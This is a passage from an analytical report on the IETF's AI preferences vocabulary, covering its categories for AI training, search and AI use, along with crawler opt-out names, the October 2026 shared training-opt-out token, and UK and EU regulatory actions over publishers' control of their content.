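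Draft 03 went to last call, the IETF's round of final comments, in September 2025. Participants objected to every remaining category, and one proposed replacing nearly all of them. The chairs' slides for the next meeting, IETF's *AI Preferences* (2025), state that the last call failed. They explain that the group seemed close to agreement in the spring, but nobody saw then how strong the disagreements were, and many people had joined since. The IETF moved the group's deadline from August 2025 to August 2026, which the group has also missed.

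### The turn from inputs to outputs

Until it met in Zürich from 30 September to 2 October 2025, the group had based its vocabulary on a clear division between training a model and deploying the finished one. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* describes how the group gave up this division.

Several participants, including some from AI developers that also run search engines, argued that the deployment categories should describe what the user sees, because that is where a list of links differs from a summary. A drafting team therefore proposed a category called AI Output, for content used to generate what a system presents to its clients. Search became part of AI Output, with the extra conditions that the system link to the source and show only verbatim excerpts.

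The proposal still left training in a separate category, and participants noticed that this would defeat its purpose. A publisher who allowed search but refused training would be permitting only part of what a search engine does. A representative of one search provider confirmed that there is a strong need in ordinary search today to train models on the indexed content.

The search companies had an interest in this claim because it protects their freedom to train. The record of the Google antitrust case supports it only in part. A search engine can leave any one newspaper out of its training, but it might rank results worse if most publishers refused. Two months earlier, Open Future had argued that a company could use content in a working search system without using it to train or improve that system. In April 2026, some participants were still debating whether the training was necessary.

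The drafting team's final proposal in Zürich classified training by what it produces. Allowing search would include any model training needed to produce search results, and a separate category would cover training general-purpose models. The team could not agree on the name "search", because people mean very different things by it, so it used "Lederhosen" as a placeholder.

At the IETF's full meeting in Montreal in November 2025, the group decided that Search should not be part of AI Output and that AI Output was too unclear to keep. In slides for the meeting, the editor asked whether "output" means what a person sees or anything that leaves the system, which matters when one AI agent passes its result to another. The editor also asked how a company that uses an article internally without showing it could keep the article from affecting its output. The editors then removed AI Output, leaving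 only Foundation Model Production and Search in draft 05.

### How Search overrides training

Keller and Thomson keep the Zürich idea in draft 08. Their Search category covers applications whose main purpose is to "select assets and direct users to the location of those assets". An asset is a digital file or stream of data, such as an article. If the application shows the article, it must link to where it found the article, and any excerpts must help users judge whether the result is relevant.

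Allowing Search also allows all processing inside the application, including training AI models, as long as the company uses those models and their output only for search of this kind. Search then overrides the other two categories wherever they overlap. If a newspaper refuses AI Training and allows Search, a search engine may still train a model on its articles to translate headlines in search results, but it may not use that model in a chatbot.

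The override works in both directions. A site that allows AI Training but refuses Search also refuses the training of models used only for a search engine.

At the group's April 2026 meeting in Toronto, a participant warned that search companies could use this permission to train broad models under the guise of search. Draft 08 addresses that risk in its wording with the term "exclusively", but only the company can see where it uses a model.

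### What counts as AI training

During the last call, participants had disputed the definitions of "AI" and "machine learning", and the editors hoped that "foundation model" was a clearer concept. In draft 05, Keller and Thomson described foundation models as large models that are trained on very large numbers of assets and suit a wide range of uses.

Participants then disagreed about the word "large". IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), the minutes from March, records that existing definitions share a common core but use very different numbers. One participant considered any threshold based on the number of parameters dangerous, because researchers keep making smaller models more capable. With "large" in the definition, a developer could have trained a compact chatbot on refused articles and argued that the refusal did not cover it. The group agreed in Toronto to delete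 "large", according to IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026).

It also had to decide whether a refusal of training should cover classifiers, which sort content instead of generating it. Spam filters and programs that detect images of child sexual abuse are classifiers, and few publishers want to hinder them. One option in Toronto limited the category to models that could generate content or were designed to do so, while the other covered AI models in general.

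Supporters of the broader option feared a "bait-and-switch", in which a company could say it was training a classifier, ignore the publisher's refusal, and later use the same model to write text. The people in the room strongly preferred the broader option, but the text later moved back towards generative models. Keller and Thomson's draft 07 referred to a model used to generate synthetic content. Draft 08 defines AI Training as "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model".

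Under draft 08, a model is generative if people use it, or can obtain it, to generate synthetic content. The ability to generate such content is not enough. If a company fine-tunes a general language model on the newspaper's archive and uses it only to sort customers' emails, the newspaper's refusal does not apply, even though the model could write articles. Nor does the refusal apply to a model that scores pages for a search engine, even if the model outputs an explanation of each score.

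This protects useful classifiers, but it could again let a company train a model for one purpose and then use it for another. If the company later connects its email sorter to a public chatbot, the sorter meets the definition of a generative model, but the draft does not settle whether the earlier training then breached the refusal. If the answer depends on what the company intended when it trained the sorter, outsiders would find a breach very hard to prove.

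A further clause would require a company that distributes a trained model to pass on the preferences attached to the training data, or to indicate which uses are consistent with them. A buyer would then know that it must not turn the email sorter into a chatbot. The group has not decided whether to keep this clause.

Participants used "fine-tuning" for several techniques, and some applied it to prompt engineering, the careful wording of a model's instructions. In March one participant suggested asking whether the model's weights (its parameters) change. In Toronto the group preferred to avoid the terms "weights" and "parameters", which might become outdated or create loopholes, but the editors returned to "learned parameters" in draft 07.

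The test clearly excludes retrieval, but it is less clear whether it covers low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method. LoRA usually leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. A company could argue that it has modified nothing, though the combined model clearly behaves differently. Someone in Toronto proposed a note saying that LoRA counts as training, but draft 08 does not include one.

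### Excerpts, translations and summaries

Under the Zürich proposal, search could show only verbatim excerpts. Compliance was easy to check because anyone could compare an excerpt with the article. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the Montreal meeting that the group warns may be inaccurate, reports that a blogger found the rule useful and easy to explain to other creators. Another participant pointed out that a verbatim excerpt can still replace a visit to the publisher's site.

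But the rule would have prevented a search engine from translating a headline or reading it aloud. In Toronto, one participant thought a search preference should not govern translation, while another argued that small changes to the text help people navigate. A poll came out 75% to 25% in favour of removing the word "verbatim". The next day, the group struggled to explain how a harmless change differs from a summary.

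Draft 08 allows translation, transcription and text-to-speech for titles and excerpts, and excludes the use of articles to generate summaries. These rules settle the clearest cases, but they don't cover a search engine that has a language model shorten or reword a sentence from the article. Some people would call the result an excerpt and others a summary.

Excerpt length is another gap. Draft 07 stated that a site's existing limits on snippet size still applied when a search engine translated or otherwise adapted the text. The editors dropped that sentence in draft 08. The remaining rule, that excerpts must help users judge relevance, limits length only weakly. If someone searches for a museum's opening hours, an excerpt containing them shows that the page is relevant but also makes visiting the page unnecessary.

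The definition also has to make clear which products count as search. Participants wanted to include news feeds, where the reader types no query, but worried about accidentally including television programme guides. The "primary purpose" test probably covers a feed of headlines with links. It works less well for a service that places a long AI answer above ten links, since the company and the publisher may disagree about which part is primary. The exclusion of summaries helps here because it applies whatever else is on the page.

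### AI Use and the pasted link

Publishers kept pressing for a category that covers AI answers. In Toronto, their representatives cited data showing that crawlers for AI answers were replacing search traffic and sharply reducing visits to small publishers. They also feared damage to their reputation when an AI system credits them with something they never published, such as a "Frankenstein recipe" that combines several sources. One participant, writing for the publishing organisation EDRLab, wondered why the group spent so much time on search when the category for AI answers mattered more.

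Draft 08 brings back AI Use with a narrower definition. The term now covers the use of an asset as input to a generative model, unless the asset was "directly provided by the user". Both restrictions answer earlier objections. A spam filter that reads an article isn't using a generative model, and a student who uploads a legally acquired report to a chatbot is providing it directly.

A participant in London had raised almost exactly this case, asking why it should matter if an AI agent opens a PDF report when nobody would object to someone opening it in an ordinary reader. An editor replied that publishers choose the PDF format partly to control how the report looks. That explains the publisher's interest, but it does not justify controlling what people do with a file on their own computers.

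A pasted link is harder to classify. Suppose a reader pastes the address of the newspaper's article into a chatbot and asks for a summary. The reader chose the article, but the company must fetch its text. Keller and Thomson mark this as an open issue. If a link counts as providing the article, people can bypass the newspaper's refusal by pasting the address. If it doesn't, the refusal also applies when a reader with poor eyesight asks a chatbot to describe the page already open in the browser.

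Agents make the distinction even harder to draw. If a reader asks an agent to compare three reviews of a restaurant without saying which ones, the agent chooses the pages, so this is AI Use under either answer. If the reader pastes a link to one review and the agent follows its links to two others, the reader has provided at most the first.

Some publishers would accept AI answers under certain conditions. One participant in Toronto suggested a preference that allows generative features only with attribution and links. Draft 08 cannot express this, because each category takes only yes or no. Its format allows extra parameters after the yes or no, but the editors have defined none. The conditional approach of CC signals would need parameters of this kind.

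### Uses that fit no category

After Montreal, the group removed Automated Processing, the only category broad enough to match the EU's definition of text and data mining. Supporters of the category had wanted protection against unforeseeable uses. According to IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), Krishnan argued in June 2025 that a site could refuse everything and then allow only the uses it understood and endorsed. In Montreal another participant added that publishers often cannot tell who owns a crawler or what it is for, so they cannot choose between narrow purposes.

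Opponents replied that a category designed to catch unforeseen uses would also catch good ones. Even without AI, video captioning software and screen readers, which read web pages aloud to blind people, would be covered because they process content automatically. One participant compared the plan with an earlier IETF effort to standardize detailed preferences about location data, which had not led to wide use.

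Ted Hardie, a long-time IETF participant, suggested replacing the outer category with a separate answer for "unknown uses". Thomson objected that a use unknown to the publisher would also be unknown to the recipient, who could not tell when the answer applied. Thomson proposed a different limit, excluding processing on behalf of a single human user. That would have protected screen readers, but the group did not agree on it.

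Because the vocabulary has no catch-all category, it doesn't cover some kinds of mining. Suppose a bank trains a model on a newspaper's articles to predict share prices. The model generates no text, the bank runs no search service, and the articles aren't fed into a generative model. Draft 08 gives the newspaper no way to refuse this use. In the EU, the newspaper could refuse it by reserving text and data mining in another way, such as through the TDM Reservation Protocol.

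A catch-all category may still be added. Draft 05 barred later extensions from adding a category that contained an existing one, which would have ruled out a catch-all permanently. Draft 08 drops this ban and requires only that whoever defines a new category explain how to resolve overlaps.

### Disabled readers, research and archives

Earlier drafts named good reasons to ignore a preference. Draft 05 gave four examples:

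- people with disabilities, or organisations working for them, who need captions or accessible formats
- heritage organisations that make historical web collections easier to use
- educational institutions that support scholars' research
- websites that scan uploaded files for harmful content

In Toronto, one supporter of the list argued that libraries and universities avoid legal risk and, without it, might obey preferences that the law lets them ignore. Another participant wanted to turn the examples into formal exclusions, so nobody would have to defend them again in each category. A third objected that the group had no mandate to write exceptions that resemble licence terms. Some also found a proposed account of past practice too close to American ideas such as fair use.

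The editors deleted the list of examples. Draft 08 states that preferences don't affect applicable law, including copyright exceptions, and does not say when anyone should follow them. The deletion changes little for a European university, which can mine articles for research even when the rightsholder has reserved its rights. An archive in a country without a clear exception loses the reassurance that the list would have given it.

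The list might not have helped many disabled readers. A participant in Montreal warned that most of them rely on general commercial tools, not on specialist organisations. A company that builds such a tool gains nothing from working out which requests come from people who need an accessible version, so it might obey every "no" and harm these readers unintentionally. The exemption for material from the user, if it includes links, would protect them more reliably than a list of reasons that each company has to interpret.

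### Allowed, disallowed, unknown

A recipient of a signal ends up with one of three values for each category. In the format that the draft gives as an example, a publisher writes `y` for allowed and `n` for disallowed. If the publisher doesn't mention a category, its value is unknown:

```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

Here AI Training is disallowed, Search is allowed and AI Use is unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on what a recipient should do with an unknown value. One company may treat it as permission, while another may ask first. European copyright law treats silence as permission for text and data mining, but other countries have different rules.

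The draft's format is strict about spelling. A publisher who writes `Train-AI=n` has expressed no preference, because capital letters make the software reject the whole line. Mistakes therefore tend to cancel a refusal. The P3P privacy policies had the same weakness, since Internet Explorer let faulty policies through.

Several statements may apply to one article, for example when a site's robots.txt and an HTTP header disagree. The recipient then compares the answers category by category:

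| First statement | Second statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Allowed | Unknown | Allowed |
| Disallowed | Unknown | Disallowed |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

When statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies unless the recipient has another way to resolve the conflict, such as a contract. Within a single statement, the last value applies, so `search=n, search=y` allows Search.

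In London, some participants worried that the rule would confuse people who write robots.txt files, where an allowing rule wins a tie. It also favours whoever refuses, whether or not they have the right to decide. This protects a photographer whose publisher is careless, but it can also override an author's wishes. If a scientist wants AI companies to train on a public report and says so in the file's metadata, but the platform hosting it refuses training for every page, the platform's refusal prevails.

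### Seven uses of one article

Suppose the newspaper attaches `train-ai=n, search=y` to its election article, hoping to keep the article in search engines but prevent its use in AI. The table shows how draft 08 applies to seven uses.

| Use | Category | Result | Where the text leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a chatbot's model | AI Training | Refused | Little |
| Fine-tuning that model on the newspaper's style | AI Training | Refused | Whether LoRA modifies "learned parameters" |
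| Training a ranker for a search engine | Search | Allowed | Which rule applies if a chatbot also uses the ranker |
| A snippet with a link | Search | Allowed | How long it may be, and whether a model may reword it |
| An AI summary above the search results | AI Use | Unknown | Little about the category, but recipients may treat "unknown" differently |
| A chatbot's answer that draws on the article and links to it | AI Use | Unknown | Whether an answer made up of short quotations and links counts as Search |
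| A chatbot's summary of the article after a reader pastes the link | AI Use or none | Unknown, or outside the vocabulary | Whether a link counts as material from the user |

The newspaper has not refused AI summaries or grounded answers, because it said nothing about AI Use. Allowing Search neither permits nor refuses summaries. To refuse both summaries and grounded answers, the newspaper must write `train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y`. Both then change from unknown to refused, and only the pasted link remains unknown.

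The newspaper's preferences neither allow nor refuse the training of a ranker that serves both search and a chatbot, as Google's RankEmbed does. Its permission for Search covers only models that serve search alone, and its refusal of AI Training does not apply because a ranker isn't a generative model. Adding `ai-use=n` does not change that.

A company might also train a generative model on its chatbot's logs. Participants in Toronto agreed that a company must respect the AI Training preference if retrieval leads to training. If a log contains a retrieved article, training on the log is clearly a use of the article. The draft doesn't settle whether the company is still using the article if it deletes the article and trains on the chatbot's summary of it.

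These doubts affect the definability test differently in each category. Two careful readers would agree on how to classify pretraining, a plain snippet and an AI summary, and probably most fine-tuning. They could easily disagree about pasted links and rewording in search results. The training opt-out that four large companies backed in October 2026 uses the draft's definition of AI Training, so the doubts about LoRA and classifiers also matter outside the working group.

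### Objections to the whole project

Many people doubt the value of preferences that recipients may ignore. The draft provides no enforcement, and participants in Montreal recalled that robots.txt had not given people much control. The chairs answered in Zürich that publishers had no standard, widely recognised way to express any preference about AI, so even a limited vocabulary would be an improvement. It would help define preferences, but a shared definition alone gives a company no reason to comply.

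Other participants feared instead that the preferences would become binding. One argued in Montreal that the European Commission would probably treat an IETF standard as binding through the Code of Practice for AI models, so the group had a duty to keep the categories narrow. Keller replied that current EU law did not refer to the group's work or make it mandatory. Open Future has also pointed out that the code's commitment concerns the training of general-purpose models and would not add legal weight to a refusal of AI Use.

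The IETF vocabulary would probably count for training under the code if it were finished and adopted as a standard, but it has not reached that stage. A refusal of AI Use would need a different legal basis. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion suggests that European press publishers' rights over AI answers depend on how the answer is worded, not on a machine-readable refusal.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objects to the control itself. In an article reprinted by Techdirt as *The Free And Open Web Is Under Attack At The IETF* (2026), it argues that automated access supports journalism, web archives, price comparison and research into discrimination. The EFF accepts that AI crawlers strain websites and may take away their income, but believes the proposals would give website operators a veto over important uses, especially if some countries make the signals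 binding. A participant in Toronto similarly argued that controlling information after publication conflicts with the basic bargain of publishing on the open web.

Publishers reply that the bargain included visitors, and that AI answers take those visitors away. In Montreal, one participant added that vague preferences help the largest companies, which can bundle search with AI summaries and leave sites to accept or refuse both. If sites cannot refuse only the summaries, some will block crawlers completely, which harms archives and researchers more than refusing AI Use would.

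The EFF's examples also fit draft 08 less well than the earlier drafts. The earlier category of Automated Processing would have covered both storing a web page in an archive and a statistical study of job advertisements, but neither is AI Training, AI Use or Search. The group has separated access from use, so nothing in the vocabulary requires a server to block anyone. The EFF most strongly criticizes another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, which is developing ways for crawlers to prove their identity. The EFF objects that sites could then admit only crawlers that pay.

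A third objection is that the discussion has focused on publishers and AI companies and left out readers. In *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, digitalmedusa argues that an opt-out under a broad definition may also block summaries, translations and assistants that people rely on. The article criticises the text that followed the Toronto meeting, which covered using an asset in the "production or refinement" of a model that can generate content, and warns that this could be read to include a summary. Draft 08's reference to learned parameters largely removes that reading for AI Training, but AI Use now explicitly covers summaries.

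The article also questions the reason for the change. Some participants had rejected "foundation model" because companies could evade a refusal by calling their models something else. The article argues that if the standard has no enforcement, evasion is a matter for courts, and the group should not broaden a definition to prevent it. But definitions matter in court too, because a court or regulator can act against evasion only if the text makes clear what the publisher refused.

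An individual draft submitted to the IETF, which has no official standing, raises concerns about how refusals would work in practice. Courts decide whether a reuse is lawful after hearing both sides, while software acts on a signal immediately, and the person affected may never learn why a tool declined to help. Some participants concluded in Montreal that legislators, not engineers, should weigh readers' interests against publishers'. The chairs have taken a similar view of their own role. According to the minutes of a March meeting (IETF, 2026), Nottingham called the effects on assistive technology and users' rights "a bit of a minefield" and stressed that the group was writing a framework for preferences, not a legal one.

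## Crawler names and the shared training opt-out of October 2026

While the IETF group argued over definitions, AI companies were already using different crawler names for different purposes. On 30 October 2026, four of them backed a single crawler name for AI training.

### A name for each purpose

OpenAI's crawler documentation describes three names that matter to a newspaper:

| Name | What it fetches pages for | Effect of a ban in robots.txt |
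|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Training OpenAI's generative models | GPTBot stops collecting the site's pages |
| OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT's search feature | Search answers no longer draw on the site, though ChatGPT may still show a bare link |
| ChatGPT-User | A request from a particular user | Perhaps none, because OpenAI regards the user as the one asking for the page |

Anthropic divides its crawlers the same way, into ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for user requests. If the newspaper wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers but refuses training, it can write:

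```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

These rules control fetching, and the purpose depends on OpenAI's promise about how it uses the pages each crawler collects. OAI-SearchBot fetches the full text of the election article, which would be as useful for training as GPTBot's copy. If a site allows both crawlers, OpenAI may fetch a page once and use it for both search and training, so one line in the newspaper's server log can represent two uses.

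The IETF group has left open whether a pasted link counts as material from the user, a question that applies to ChatGPT-User. OpenAI in effect treats pasted links as user material in its own products.

### What Google-Extended leaves out

Google-Extended is a name used in robots.txt rules, not a separate crawler. Googlebot fetches the page as usual, and Google checks the rule for Google-Extended before using the stored copy. A publisher can therefore refuse some uses without leaving Google Search, which blocking Googlebot would not allow. However, the refusal leaves no trace in the server log.

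The meaning of the name has also broadened. 9to5Google's *Google lets sites control whether they are used for Bard* (2023) described it as a control over training for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and for Vertex AI, its service for business customers. It now also governs grounding in the Gemini app and on Vertex AI, so a site that added the line in 2023 and never changed it now refuses grounding too, a use that the launch coverage did not mention.

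It has never covered AI Overviews or AI Mode, because Google treats them as part of Search. Until the Search Console setting arrived in June 2026, a publisher who wanted to stay out of them had to limit the snippets Google could show. According to Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, those limits apply to AI Overviews too. But a publisher who forbids snippets also loses the text under its ordinary search results, which helps readers decide whether to click.

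The Search Console setting removes that drawback, but it is hardly a purpose signal. The newspaper chooses it in its Google account, for a whole site or for a section registered separately, and the choice does not appear on the newspaper's pages. Other companies cannot read it, and neither can anyone who later assembles a dataset from those pages.

#### The testimony of May 2025

At the remedies trial in the US search case against Google, Bloomberg reported on the testimony of Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. According to an internal document shown in court, removing material from publishers who had opted out cut one body of Google's training text from 160 billion tokens to 80 billion.

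That filter applied to DeepMind's training. Collins confirmed to a government lawyer that Google's search division, once it had the Gemini model, could train it on the material publishers had withheld, for use in search. The Search team fine-tunes the version of Gemini behind AI Overviews, so it could train that model on articles whose publishers had opted out through Google-Extended.

The halving is much larger than the 8% of tokens that Fan and colleagues lost when they dropped sites that block AI crawlers, but it probably doesn't represent Google's whole corpus. JoyAI-LLM Flash, a mid-sized model, was trained on about 130 times as much text as the 160 billion tokens reported in the document, so Google was presumably filtering a selected part of its data. The testimony about the search division matters more to publishers because it concerns a rule rather than a quantity.

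The government had asked the court to make Google offer publishers a separate opt-out from AI uses, but the September 2025 ruling did not impose one.

### A purpose on the crawler's line

Google-Extended showed that robots.txt can hold a name with no crawler behind it. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, extends the idea from one company to all of them. Kevin Kelley, who leads technical work on standards at Anthropic, submitted the document to the IETF on 30 October 2026 as an individual draft, which anyone may do. It has no formal standing. The draft's own example reads:

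```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name on the first line is a "policy token". The group disallows AI training for the whole site except the press kit, for which it sets a preference in favour. AI training here means changing the learned parameters of a generative model, as Keller and Thomson define it in the IETF vocabulary.

The file format does not have to change. The robots.txt standard allows letters, hyphens and underscores in a crawler's name, so existing software accepts `__usage_ai-training`. A company that has already fetched the election article asks its robots.txt software whether a crawler with that name could fetch the article's address. If not, the company keeps the article out of training. Nobody needs to send a crawler with that name, and "Disallow" in this group forbids a use, although in every other group it forbids fetching.

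The working group's own method, from Illyes and Thomson's draft, adds a new kind of line to an ordinary group:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

A separate line about use is easier for a person to read because it looks different from the line about fetching. It can also carry the categories for search and AI use, and a server can send the same statement in an HTTP header. But Sasson points out that Google's robots.txt software drops lines it does not recognise, so the line does nothing until each company updates its software. Cooper considers the token's key advantage to be that it works with existing crawlers.

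The token also avoids repetition in robots.txt. A crawler with its own group ignores the group under the asterisk, so a newspaper with separate groups for 20 crawlers has to add a Content-Usage line 21 times. With the token, it adds one new group. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that Kelley gives avoiding this repetition as a design goal, partly because robots.txt files have a limited size.

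Capitalization errors also do less damage in crawler names. Software ignores case when matching the names, so a token in capitals still works, whereas the capitals in `Train-AI=n` cancel the refusal under the working group's format. If an allowing rule and a refusal tie, the allowing rule applies, as elsewhere in robots.txt.

#### What silence means

A group under the asterisk never applies to the token, so a newspaper that bans every crawler from its whole site has still stated no preference about training. Neither has any site whose robots.txt file was written before the draft. This protects sites from opting out by accident, but it also means that earlier crawler bans do not count as training opt-outs.

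Alex Springer, technical lead at SPUR, a publishers' coalition that works on standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted until a publisher refuses (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). Strictly, a missing group expresses no preference, but a company that trains on everything nobody has refused will treat the absence as permission.

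A group that covers only part of a site is less clear. Suppose the newspaper writes a group that refuses training for `/archive/` and mentions nothing else. Under the ordinary rules, a crawler may fetch any page that no rule matches, so the file could be read to mean that the newspaper welcomes training on today's news, or that it has no preference. The difference could matter to a court deciding whether the newspaper consented. In early November, a participant on the IETF mailing list opened a discussion of three possible readings: "no preference", "allowed" by default, and a preference in favour.

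### Four companies, one line

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support on the day Kelley submitted the draft, and Kelley told the working group the same afternoon that Anthropic had begun building support for it. Their commitments differ:

| | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Early 2027 | 1 February 2027 | "In the coming months" | Work under way, no date |
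| What a refusal covers | Training future Gemini models, and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Training | "Foundational generative AI training" | Training, as the draft defines it |
| Separate control for AI answers | Search Console, for AI Overviews and AI Mode only | A grounding preference for each page | Rules for OAI-SearchBot | Rules for Claude-SearchBot |
| If the company's own control conflicts with the line | Google-Extended prevails | A preference on the page prevails | Not stated | Not stated |

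#### Google and grounding

Several reports correctly said that the training opt-out would also remove a site from Gemini's grounded answers. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the announcement by John Mueller of Google. If a site refuses training through the shared line and does not mention Google-Extended, Google will treat the site as having refused Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounded answers.

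A publisher can override this by naming Google-Extended, but the override brings training back:

| Shared line | Google-Extended | Training of Gemini | Grounding in the Gemini app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Not mentioned | Refused | Refused |
| Refuses | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Not present | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Not present | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |

The table has no row in which a site refuses training but allows grounding. Mueller's post presents the second row as an opportunity, since sites that allow Google-Extended can receive clicks from Gemini's answers. It does not explain why one setting has to control both uses.

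Google's reading is also narrower than the draft in one respect. If the search division can still fine-tune a Gemini model on withheld articles, as Collins testified in 2025, the newspaper's refusal does not stop those articles from changing the parameters of a generative model. Mueller's post credits the IETF's definition of training, but it ties the line to Google-Extended, whose scope Google sets. Google may have changed its internal rule since the trial. Until it clarifies this, a publisher cannot assume that the line applies to the models behind AI Overviews.

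#### Microsoft and NoArchive

Microsoft gives publishers separate controls for AI training and grounding. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, gives the example of a publisher that refuses training but lets Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, cite its articles. A third value, DisallowExtended, allows grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in Web IQ, the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Grounding is allowed by default, and none of these settings affects ordinary Bing results.

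The new controls replace an older one. NoArchive began as a tag asking search engines not to show visitors a stored copy of a page. *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Google dropped the tag in 2024, a year after Microsoft repurposed it for AI. Under Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content*, content without NoArchive or the less restrictive NoCache could appear in Bing's chatbot and in training data. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's standards body IPTC, contrasts such reused tags with those created for AI, whose intent is unambiguous. A site that added NoArchive in 2010 to hide old versions of its pages was therefore opted out of Copilot in 2023 without its owner knowing.

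Microsoft will reportedly stop treating both tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. Abu-Fadel gives 1 February, but that is when Microsoft starts applying the new preferences. From 15 December 2026, sites that still use the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027. A page with no new preference by 1 March becomes available for grounding by default.

Some sites could lose their protection earlier. According to Sasson, once Microsoft detects either new preference anywhere on a site, it disregards the old tags on the whole site. If the newspaper has 100,000 pages marked NoArchive and tries the new grounding preference on 500 of them in February, the other 99,500 lose their protection. The shared line in robots.txt is one of the new preferences, so a newspaper that adds it to refuse training could, on this account, open its whole archive to grounding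 in Copilot. Sasson advises converting every page before setting any new preference.

#### Is it one signal?

Publishers can write the shared opt-out in one line, and OpenAI emphasises the work this saves. The line means the same thing to each company only where their commitments overlap, and they clearly overlap on one use, pretraining a large general model.

The newspaper's line has a different effect at each company. At Google it also removes the newspaper from the Gemini app. At Microsoft it does not, and may have the opposite effect through the retired tags. OpenAI's phrase "foundational generative AI training" may not cover fine-tuning a finished model on the newspaper's archive, which the draft's definition includes. OpenAI has promised a further statement on how it will implement the signal, which may settle whether fine-tuning is covered.

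Conflicts with older rules add to the uncertainty. A site might refuse training in the shared line but still have a group that allows GPTBot, perhaps left over from a licensing deal. OpenAI has said that its existing controls will continue to apply, but it has not explained which rule would take precedence.

A shared vocabulary could prevent most of this if the companies adopted the definition along with the name. The draft defines the purpose but has no formal standing, so a company that departs from the definition violates only its own announcement, and Google's announcement openly describes its departure.

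### The case for training alone

Cooper, who directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, finds the proposal's lack of a search token notable because Google and Microsoft, which together hold nearly the whole web search market, both back the proposal. They could have let a site declare "search yes, training no" in the same few lines, since Kelley's design allows a token for each purpose.

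Cooper also argues that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference, the stage at which a finished model produces answers. Similarly, Abu-Fadel draws on coverage of licensing deals to point out that real-time retrieval has become an important part of what AI companies pay for. A publisher can now refuse training, in which each article contributes only a tiny share of the model, but has no common way to refuse retrieval, which can replace a visit to its site.

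A search token alone would not have changed much for the newspaper, which can already allow search by admitting Googlebot and Bingbot. It has more need of a way to refuse AI answers, but the definition of AI Use is still in dispute. The companies therefore have a reasonable excuse for waiting on that category, but a weaker one for waiting on search, because the group has mostly agreed on how to define it.

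The token's supporters argue that a partial control now is better than a complete one later. Mueller's post says the token delivers the IETF's definition of training while discussion of the rest continues, and that it fits the EU Code of Practice, which recognises robots.txt. Google told Schwartz that publishers, civil society and regulators had asked for something simpler. Springer objects that four large companies should not have adopted a draft together before the IETF reviewed it. Cooper expects that the token may become the standard in practice if the four companies deploy it, whatever the IETF group decides.

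The companies that agreed on the token are rivals, so the group also has reason to be careful about competition law. On 25 November one of its chairs sent participants a message titled *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (Nottingham, 2026).

Paul Bannister, chief strategy officer at Raptive, which sells advertising for independent publishers, called the token "window dressing". The companies have not promised to stop buying text from other firms' scrapers or using Common Crawl. Bannister still thinks publishers should add the token to their many other controls. Meta has not committed to the token, though a spokesperson wrote that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences. Sasson's site, Technical SEO News, reported that Meta's commercial terms of 30 October give Meta the right to crawl and train on the websites of businesses that use its products.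 Those terms would probably outweigh an opt-out in a business's robots.txt.

### Regulators and the shared crawler

The companies choose which uses a single opt-out covers, but competition authorities can overrule them. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gained that power over Google in October 2025, when it gave the company strategic market status in search. In January 2026 it opened a consultation on publisher controls, which led to its binding ruling on AI search features in June.

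Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* reports that the ruling also entitles publishers to opt out of model training, and that Google has nine months to comply, until about March 2027. If "model training" covers the models that write AI Overviews, the ruling would close the gap that Collins described, at least for British sites. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reports that Google will offer the Search Console setting worldwide after testing it in the UK. Google has not promised to apply the rest of the ruling worldwide.

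The doubt in Digiday's headline is about what happens to sites that use the setting. In an announcement quoted by OSnews, Google warns that sites that opt out will receive no traffic or impressions from the AI features. If ten newspapers cover the same election and one opts out, Google can write the AI answer from the other nine, and that answer still appears above the ordinary link to the tenth. The tenth newspaper gains control over its text but doesn't regain the readers it hoped to win back.

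The CMA's requirement leaves Googlebot in place as a single crawler for search and AI. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, argued in January 2026 that only separate crawlers would give publishers real control. A publisher could then block the AI crawler at its own server without trusting Google to read a setting correctly, and could check its logs to see whether that crawler had visited. Publishers would still be unable to verify that Google kept the search crawler's copies out of its AI products, so the CMA would need to inspect Google's systems in either case. Cloudflare has a commercial interest here because it sells tools for blocking crawlers.

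In December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal antitrust investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is examining whether Google uses the content without appropriate payment, and whether publishers can refuse without losing their place in Search. The investigation is based on the ban on abusing a dominant position, which is separate from copyright law. Tying a use of content to search could therefore be an abuse even if the use is lawful under the text and data mining exception. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

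### Do crawlers obey?

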